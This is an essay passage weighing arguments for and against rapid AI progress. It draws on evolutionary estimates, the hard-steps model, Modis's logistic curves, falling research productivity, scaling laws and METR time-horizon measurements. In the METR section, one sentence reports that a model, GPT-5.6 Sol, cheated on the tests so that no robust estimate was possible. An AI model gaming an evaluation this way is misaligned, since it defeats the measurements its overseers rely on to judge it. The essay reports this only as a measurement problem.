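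Engineers could avoid much of this work because natural selection wasn't aiming at intelligence. Much of the selection came from contests between immune systems and parasites, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that a more efficient search might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they can't tell which. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off their lowest figure leaves a million calculations per second, which computers passed decades ago. Taking 5 off their highest leaves 10^39, far beyond any computer in prospect. This range is too wide to predict a date.

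The amount of computation evolution used may not be an upper bound on what it takes to produce human-level intelligence, because Earth may have been lucky. Suppose only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces such intelligence. Everyone able to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would still live on one of those planets, so the fact that it evolved here doesn't show that it was easy. In that case, a computer that repeated one planet's worth of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it.

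Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. This person should favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone is in one of those rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails. The self-indication assumption adds that existing is evidence for the outcome with more people. That favours tails by 100 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

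Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. But it also implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like them exist should be certain that they do. Since the assumption leads to such strong conclusions from almost no evidence, there is good reason to distrust it, or at least not to base a forecast on it.

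People who reject it can look for abilities that evolved more than once, because our existence as observers doesn't guarantee that an ability evolved repeatedly. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. So once nervous systems existed, the evolution of complex learning doesn't seem to have been a lucky accident.

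This evidence doesn't cover the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited, or the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which has happened only once. But the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from reaching it, so even an easy step might happen only once.

### Whether humans needed several lucky steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human intelligence was very unlikely to evolve (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*). Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, and Carter saw no reason why the timescale of evolution should be similar to the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He inferred that it usually takes far longer than a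 star lasts, so it evolves only on lucky planets, and mostly late. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) calls an evolutionary step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available.

The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as t^n. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that have succeeded by time t is (t/T)^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, only about a fifth of successful planets would have succeeded as early as Earth did, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have. If the model is right, there were at most a handful of hard steps, and everything else came about through ordinary evolution.

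The model also explains why a step's duration doesn't show how difficult it was. Suppose many burglars each have an hour to pick five locks, several of which take most people much longer than an hour. The few who succeed must have been quick with every lock, so they spend about as long on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a hundred. For the same reason, the hard steps in Earth's history should be spaced fairly evenly.

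For AI, the most important question is whether any hard step came recently. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one occurred after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yudkowsky thinks even one is implausible, because hard steps typically take a billion years or so and the separation was only a few million years ago. This is a good argument if the step could happen only in an ape. But if much earlier animals already met its preconditions, the wait began long before the separation and could have ended in our lineage. A hard step between apes and humans therefore remains possible, although the evidence gives no particular reason to believe in one.

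Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest, as the hard-steps model predicts. But the main evidence that each was improbable is that it happened only once, which could have other explanations. For example, other lineages might have made the same step and died out. The long delays could also have occurred because Earth's surface had to change before complex cells, animals or people could live on it.

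They offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but don't claim to have refuted it. If they are right, human-level intelligence may be a fairly probable result of evolution, which would make Earth's history a better guide to how hard it is to produce intelligence. That would support the possibility of human-level AI but wouldn't show how soon it will come, because engineers don't have to wait for a planet to change. Even if evolution did have to pass several hard steps, AI could still be possible, since engineers can build things that evolution almost never produces, such as wheels.

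### Where language models fit

Today's most capable AI systems grew out of language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Their development hasn't followed the path of human evolution. Yudkowsky imagined AI climbing a ladder from lizard to mouse to chimpanzee to human, with the last stretch going quickly. He wrote that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Language models can write proofs but can't do most of what a mouse does, so it is hard to place them on this ladder. Yudkowsky also allowed that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be exceptionally good at programming and improve itself. A feedback loop in AI research might therefore not require human-level ability in everything.

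Language models also complicate the cultural account because they start with much of what civilization has written down, unlike the gifted but uneducated person of 10,000 years ago in Chollet's example. But a model can gain this existing knowledge only once, and further progress depends on discovering things that nobody has written down. Smith reports a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which suggests that AI can already do this, at least in mathematics.

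Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never reach superintelligence. They do learn inefficiently, since a child learns to speak from some tens of millions of words, whereas the largest models train on trillions. A much better learning algorithm must therefore be possible, but that doesn't show that AI needs one to do AI research, or that people will have to find it without AI's help. Byrnes expects language models to help only as ordinary research tools do, but he isn't sure it would matter if they found the new algorithm. If they did, his sharp takeoff could begin within the feedback loop of AI improving AI, which he considers unnecessary.

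## The evidence for slow growth: levelling curves and costlier ideas

Like the human brain, the history of inventions is a record of how fast intelligence can improve. Several people who have measured that history think technology is already levelling off. Others have found that it still advances at a steady pace, but only because many more researchers work on it each decade. The evidence that progress requires more and more researchers is much stronger than the evidence that it is levelling off.

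### Why the early part of an S-curve misleads

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil used, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to Fisher and Severini, the long dispute between Modis and Kurzweil is almost entirely about whether human progress follows an exponential or only the middle of a logistic curve, or S-curve. Modis has said that he has probably made "the greatest number of logistic fits" of anyone in history.

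Modis starts from growth under competition. Rabbits, for example, multiply until food runs short, and then their number levels off. He thinks the complexity of human societies grows in the same way. Complex things create room for more complex things, much as rabbits breed more rabbits, but past a certain density of connections a system becomes less able to adapt. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called this problem a "complexity catastrophe".

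On a logistic curve, the growth rate equals the unlimited rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling that is still unused. The table shows how little the ceiling slows growth at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of the unlimited rate | Where the early exponential would be by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01% of the ceiling |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 25% | 75% | 33% |
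| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 900% |

Between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, a technology grows tenfold while its growth rate drops by less than a tenth. Most historical data are too rough to show such a small change. By the halfway point, extending the early trend would give a forecast twice the actual level. The technology also adds the most in absolute terms each year at the halfway point, so change looks most dramatic when the growth rate has already halved. Modis thinks we are at about that point now.

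### Five missing milestones

Modis tried to find the ceiling for history as a whole. He used 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, distilled from thirteen sources. He assumes that all 28 are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each adds is then inversely proportional to the wait that follows it. By his dates, the milestone for modern physics, radio and the car came 50 years before the one for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, which came 45 years before the Internet. The first two therefore add almost the same complexity.

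Modis fitted a logistic and an exponential to these scores, and both matched about equally well except at the last point. On the exponential, the 45-year wait should have been about 29 years. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), an update prepared for a 2021 symposium, Modis compared the two curves' next predictions. The exponential predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic predicted the next one in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. Modis had seen many small advances but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and he concluded that the exponential had failed.

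However, the exponential he tested is extreme, because complexity grows exponentially with each milestone rather than each year. Each wait between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so the waits add up to a finite time and infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2021. In calendar time this curve is a hyperbola, which Kurzweil wasn't predicting. He had refused in 2006 to extend the milestone trend, and he dated the Singularity to 2045. The missing milestones are good evidence against a singularity in 2021, but they don't rule out slower kinds of acceleration.

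Deciding whether a milestone has arrived also takes judgement. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet and the printing press. It came ten years earlier than his logistic curve predicted and fourteen years later than his exponential curve predicted. He dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. It led to his 2023 milestone, yet in 2021 Modis reported that nothing of the first importance had happened. He thinks recent decades are unlikely to contain unrecognized milestones, but his own list suggests otherwise.

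The newer list combines 128 events. Most come from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions Modis checked and edited. A language model therefore helped choose the turning points, the latest of which is AI. Modis also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and a few scientists each proposed one or two additions.

Like Schmidhuber, he recognizes that milestones may seem to crowd towards the present only because people remember recent events better. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was. He answers the memory objection by arguing that the fit depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that nobody would have forgotten an event of that importance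 in so short a period. This is reasonable, but it means that a curve covering 700,000 years depends mainly on about six dates.

The decline Modis predicts hasn't appeared in his data yet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists fourteen milestones, and no wait between them is longer than the one before it. The last four waits are about 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. His fit puts the next milestone around 2050, 27 years after AI, and the following one around 2085. So even if he is right, the first longer wait won't end for almost sixty years. So far he has found that the waits are shrinking more slowly than they used to. The peak of his curve has also moved. His 2002 study put the Internet at the top, but now that he has added AI, the Internet falls slightly before it.

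Still, his forecast could be refuted, since another milestone of this size in the 2030s would come far too early for his curve. He is more cautious in his 2026 paper than in his earlier ones, calling the milestones a heuristic and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

Modis also connects complexity with population. On his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity. That gap is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He doesn't claim this proves a causal link, and the falling half of the complexity curve is still a forecast. But if people do drive innovation in this way, his predicted slowdown assumes people will remain the only researchers.

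### New curves on top of old ones

The standard reply to Modis is Kurzweil's argument that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose one technology levels off at 1 unit of performance, and every decade another appears that adds ten times as much as the one before. The total is about 1, 11, 111 and 1,111 at the end of successive decades, so it grows roughly tenfold each decade even though every technology except the newest has stopped improving.

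But the result depends on the size and timing of the new curves. If each new technology adds 10 units instead, the total grows linearly, from 10 to 20, 30 and 40. If each takes longer to arrive than the last, growth can slow even when the steps get larger. S-curves therefore add up to an exponential only if replacements arrive at regular intervals and improve by a constant factor, and neither is guaranteed by the earlier curves.

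Modis's fit has the opposite weakness. He draws a single logistic curve through all of human history, which assumes that no new curve will start on top of it. Whether one starts depends on how much work it takes to find the next technology, which researchers have tried to measure more directly.

### Fewer inventions per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published chronology of science and technology and divided each year's count by the world's population. He found that the rate per person peaked in 1873. US patents per resident peaked in 1916. He concluded that technology was already at 85% of its economic limit, beyond which further inventions are possible but not worth the cost, and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

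The number of innovations per person can fall while the total rises. On Huebner's fitted curve, the world produced about 16 important innovations a year per billion people in 1873 and about 6 in 2000. The population more than quadrupled over that period, so the total rose from about 21 a year to about 36. His result is better evidence that inventions were getting harder to make than that technology was slowing down.

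Huebner's figure of 85% depends largely on the shape he chose. A bell curve has to fall towards zero after its peak, which makes the total number of inventions finite, so any such fit will yield a limit. The same curve implies that the yearly rate of innovation fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2024, to below three innovations per billion people, a rate matched in the Dark Ages. That is a strange description of those years, although Huebner said he didn't mean to predict exact dates, and nobody can check the implied decline without extending his list by the same criteria.

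His patent series looks less like a bell curve than he suggested. Reason (2005) noted that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. Patents also vary enormously in value, but a simple count weights them equally. ITIF's *Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t Always Represent Innovation* (2025) examined a random sample of 15 US patents from one week in October 2025. Ten of them, including one for a smartphone grip, seemed to offer little or no gain in productivity.

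Productivity can be measured without choosing or weighing inventions. The economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) tracks the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. In the United States it averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. Productivity doubles in 37 years at the fastest of these rates and in more than 170 at the slowest. Gordon argues that inventions such as electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing transformed life in ways that can happen only once, while computers brought a boost that lasted about a decade.

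Gordon's figures show a real economic slowdown, but they measure technology only indirectly. ITIF argues that innovation and productivity gains often have little to do with each other. Slow adoption also delays any effect of better AI on the statistics. And growth was faster from 1994 to 2004 after more than twenty slow years, so a long slow period doesn't rule out a revival. Gordon's evidence is more useful for judging how fast AI will change the economy than for judging how fast AI itself will improve.

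### More researchers for the same progress

The best evidence comes from the cost of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, which allows for differences in pay and skill. Chip density kept doubling at about the same pace from the early 1970s to 2014, but the effective number of researchers needed to achieve this rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, and the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to maintain that pace.

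They found the same pattern in crop yields, in individual firms and in the US economy as a whole, where research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. Clancy reviews their evidence alongside related studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and also finds that in many fields, each improvement takes more and more research.

Research productivity is falling outside the United States too. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* estimates that it has been falling by 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% a year in China, rates that halve it in about 13 and 3 years respectively. The German figure closely matches the American one. The Chinese decline is so fast that harder ideas are probably not the only cause. A country that expands its research very quickly will hire less experienced people and fund overlapping projects, and both reduce the output per researcher.

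Nintil, a blog on science and technology, points out that Bloom and colleagues don't claim progress has stopped. In some of their models, they accept that chips and crops have been improving as usual and calculate how much more research it takes to keep this up. Their results therefore don't confirm Huebner's limit, because an industry can keep improving exponentially for decades while its researchers become less and less productive, as the chip industry did.

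The word "harder" has also drawn an objection. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. The draft put the increase in chip researchers at 25-fold, which would mean each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as one in the early 1970s.

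Both sides have the data right. Each researcher's contribution fell to a small fraction of what it had been when measured as a percentage, but rose enormously when measured in transistors. The percentage is the better measure for the question of an explosion, because a process that adds the same amount every year grows ever more slowly in percentage terms. But using it assumes that each doubling of a chip's density is equally valuable, which may not be true.

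### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which explains why progress might get harder in this way. They attribute it to a "complexity brake", meaning that scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Their main example is the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the closer researchers look at it, the more variation they find among its neurons. They write that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

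They apply this to Kurzweil's date of 2045. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they think hardware won't be enough without the right software, which scientists could get in three ways: by working out how the brain produces thought, copying a brain in detail, or building something equivalent from scratch. Copying would still require theory, because a perfect scan doesn't show what each part does. They think AI research is subject to the same brake and that its progress is too irregular to extrapolate. In extracts on the website *Existential risk from AI*, they remark that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

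AI Impacts objects that Allen offers no measure of progress in either brain science or AI. Without one, it is hard to tell whether progress is too slow to reach the Singularity by a particular date. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in other fields and found that research does get harder as a field advances, as Allen argued. Their findings don't support him on the pace of progress, however. Research in chipmaking became much harder, but chip density still doubled every two years because companies kept adding researchers. Whether a field slows down depends on how quickly its research gets harder and how fast its workforce grows, and Allen and Greaves wrote mainly about the increasing difficulty.

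Their argument is also weaker for engineering than for science. A biologist who wants to explain the brain has to deal with all its variation, but an engineer only needs something that works. AI developers have made a lot of progress by building systems from scratch, with no detailed theory of human thought and a rather poor understanding of why their own systems work. This avoids the difficulty of explaining the brain, though better designs and training methods can still get harder to find.

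### When the technology supplies the researchers

As long as people do all the research, these data favour the view that growth will slow, because the number of researchers can't keep doubling every ten or thirteen years if the population levels off. By 2014, chip density had doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling had required about 15% more researchers to keep the pace. If chipmakers had stopped adding researchers then, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last. After ten more, a doubling would have taken nearly eight years instead of two.

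If progress itself supplies the researchers, the same figures can be evidence for accelerating growth. The condition that r is above 1 then means that each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last to happen in the same time. Chips needed only 1.15 times as much, but the US economy needed far more than twice as much. At Gordon's fastest rate, productivity doubles in 37 years, and research effort that doubles every 13 years grows about sevenfold in that time.

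Research productivity is falling in both chips and the whole economy, yet chips are well on the explosive side of the line and the economy is well on the other. So we need to know how much harder ideas get to find with each doubling, not just that they are getting harder, and that evidence has to come from AI research itself. The comparison is also rough, since doubling chip density and doubling an economy's productivity are very different achievements, and the ratio depends on which one is measured.

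Huebner allowed for something like this. Besides an economic limit, he suggested that the human brain might limit innovation because it can't absorb all the information now available. He listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. On that reading, his falling curve describes how much one person can do and doesn't limit what a larger or faster workforce could achieve.

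The chip data also show that Bostrom was wrong to assume that constant effort had kept Moore's law going. Effort grew 18-fold, but capacity (I) grew about two-million-fold, so the effort per unit of capacity fell roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. If machines whose research effort was proportional to I took over the work, his equation would still give hyperbolic growth.

That only works if I is a count of transistors, and as Thorstad objected, a count of transistors doesn't measure intelligence.

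## Whether scaling can carry the trend further

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers. AI developers have relied heavily on scale, which is easier to buy. When they train a larger neural network on more data with more compute, its performance improves along a smooth, predictable curve. As long as that curve holds, AI can keep improving without a new theory of intelligence. People disagree about how long anyone can pay for this and how much the measured improvements matter.

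### What a scaling law promises

During training, developers track a language model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss L falls as a power of the compute C that goes into training:

L = a · C^(−α)

Here a is a constant and α is about 0.05. (Later versions add a minimum loss, since nobody could guess every word of a text.) Similar laws relate the loss to the amount of training text and to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. On logarithmic axes each law is a straight line, and some of the lines stayed straight across seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a much larger model will do before paying to train it.

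Because the exponent is small, cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times as much compute, and three such cuts in a row take more than 500 times as much. Gains therefore stay steady if compute grows exponentially but shrink if it grows by the same amount each year. The training text has to grow too. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a given amount of compute gives the lowest loss when parameters and text increase in the same proportion, so four times the compute calls for about twice the text.

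The laws predict only the loss, so developers have to test the finished model to find out which new abilities a 10% cut brings. The laws also assume a fixed training method, and since 2024 developers have added two other ways of turning compute into performance. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers can also let a finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute with each use.

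### What the newest measurements show

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 tests in the index and says that, according to Epoch, scores began rising faster in early 2024. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is small, and a little over a year is a short time for fitting a trend.

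A straight line on this index means exponential growth in ability. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five more points go with a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can do reliably, so at 14 points a year that length would double about every four months. Scores also depend on which tests the index includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra leads because it scores 170 in mathematics, but on software it scores 164 to Fable's 167.

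METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do unaided, directly measures the length of tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people with relevant expertise take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a longer set of tasks (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new estimates, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year.

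The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short.

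By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of the tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledged in February that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. Once a model completes almost everything, a better model can't score much higher, and the estimate depends on a few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR couldn't give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests.

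METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models' ability still grows exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did much worse on other tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

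*METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Todd says the price of compute used to fall by about 30% a year, so spending on the largest training runs must have grown 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year. Revenue has so far grown faster. Todd's figures for the leading companies, which exclude Google's Gemini, show growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in early 2026. He warns that Anthropic's growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

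### Why the curves might bend

The slow-growth case is strongest on inputs, where the arithmetic is undisputed. If spending on a training run grows by 2.1 to 2.8 times a year, a billion-dollar run becomes a trillion-dollar run in seven to nine years. *METR Time Horizons* projects that continued scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Revenue can't grow faster than this for long either. An industry that earned $100 billion a year and tripled its revenue annually would outgrow the world economy within seven years.

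Like funding, supplies of electricity and memory take time to increase. Training runs have grown faster than chips' energy efficiency, so each generation of models needs more electricity, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build. Nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from three manufacturers. Todd noticed a possible sign of shortage in 2026, when the price of renting compute rose 30% in four months after years of decline. Rising demand for useful AI systems would also raise prices, so the increase doesn't show that supply has reached a limit, but it does make further scaling more expensive.

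If compute stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. Threefold to fourfold annual growth in compute amounts to 1.6 to 2 doublings a year. If software efficiency doubles about every six months, as Forethought estimated, better algorithms add two more, so losing the growth in compute would cut the total by roughly half. The loss would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

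Benchmarks may also make progress look better than it is. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that developers train models to do well on popular tests. Companies don't train on the test questions, but they pay up to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. A steep rise on one test therefore means that developers have started working on it, not that models have become better at everything. Lambert was writing in 2025, and a general speed-up since then would be evidence against his view, but his point about training for tests still applies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

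Time horizons are much shorter when the model has to be more reliable. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours, slightly above the later estimate, but an 80% horizon of only one hour. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Based on Todd's two numbers, the model would have a 90% horizon of about 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of about eight seconds. The eight-second figure is a weak estimate, because few of METR's tasks are that short and some failures are probably caused by flaws in the test, but it suggests that the model is highly reliable only on very short tasks. Even at the 50% horizon, a tool that fails half the time on 14-hour tasks is useful only when checking the result takes much less effort than doing the work.

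Records of real work also support this. From companies' internal data, Naam estimates that the longest tasks AI systems complete with 80% success (their 80% horizon) take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the benchmarks would give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

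The trend looks better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the horizon at about that success rate more than doubled in seven months, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Both results can be true if AI is quickly becoming able to complete long tasks some of the time but only slowly becoming dependable.

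### Ord and LeCun

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepted that progress has been fast but said he expects it to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks much of the recent gain came from letting models reason for longer, which companies have to pay for again with every question. More reinforcement learning is a poor substitute. In a 2025 essay, he estimated from published results that it takes ten times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from three times as much reasoning.

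Reinforcement learning was easy to expand at first because it used a tiny share of training compute. If it takes 1% of the compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total for the run by only 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar reason for expecting a return to the old seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old pace would have, a one-off gain of roughly two years' progress at the old pace.

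Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. One of his reasons is that they learn from much less data than a child does. He estimates that the largest models learn from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through their eyes, some fifty times as much. He argues that most of what people know about the physical world comes from watching and handling it and never gets written down. He wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

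His other well-known argument is that errors accumulate. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 10,000 for 10,000 tokens, so the model would almost always fail at long tasks.

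The second argument has held up poorly. Agents that complete tasks of several hours write far more than 10,000 tokens, so they must be correcting many of their mistakes. The gap between 50% and 80% horizons shows that they don't correct all of them. The data argument is harder to assess. People blind from birth grow up just as intelligent on much less visual data, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most, but they still learn from moving around and touching things. LeCun could be right about physical work and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion, which needs AI systems that are good at writing code and running experiments on computers.

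### Walls that moved

Forecasters have expected scaling to stop before. Todd points out that the faster trend began around the time people were saying that training ever larger models on text was reaching its limits. They may have been right about that method, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over, much as Kurzweil would have predicted. The newest results don't show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected to begin in 2026, at least on tasks a computer can check, and Ord's date hasn't arrived yet.

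*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a recent paper, also bears on Ord's explanation. It measures how long a task models can complete when they must answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had predicted that this time horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. If longer reasoning were the only source of progress, the horizon would hardly have changed. However, the estimate is rough because Astra scores near the test's maximum.

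Physical limits may also be further off than they look. A 2024 report by Epoch, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined power, chip supply, data and the delays in moving signals between chips. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and that power and chips were the tightest limits. Companies can also shift their existing compute to training. Lambert notes that Meta had 400,000 AI chips and trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them, or 4%. Using all of them would have allowed a run 25 times as large, equal to two to three years of growth at the historical rate. A company can do this only once, and it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments.

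Algorithms have added to the gains from compute. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company chose which comparisons to publish. But if the cost of a given amount of useful reasoning keeps falling at this rate, Ord's objection becomes much weaker.

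Anthropic's models have reportedly improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which examined the company's records, is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. The two findings may not conflict, since companies can spend money on things other than training compute.

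### How a levelling-off would look

Because each measurement has its own weaknesses, a real slowdown should appear in several of them.

| Measurement | Recent trend | Sign of levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 14 points a year | Several companies' best models gain much less than this for a year or more |
| METR's time horizons | Doubling about every four months | Doubling takes longer at both 50% and 80% success, on tasks that models are far from completing |
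| Training compute | Three- to fourfold growth a year | Growth slows first, and gains in ability shrink afterwards |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3.2-fold growth in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 | Growth stays below the 2.1 to 2.8 times a year that training costs require |

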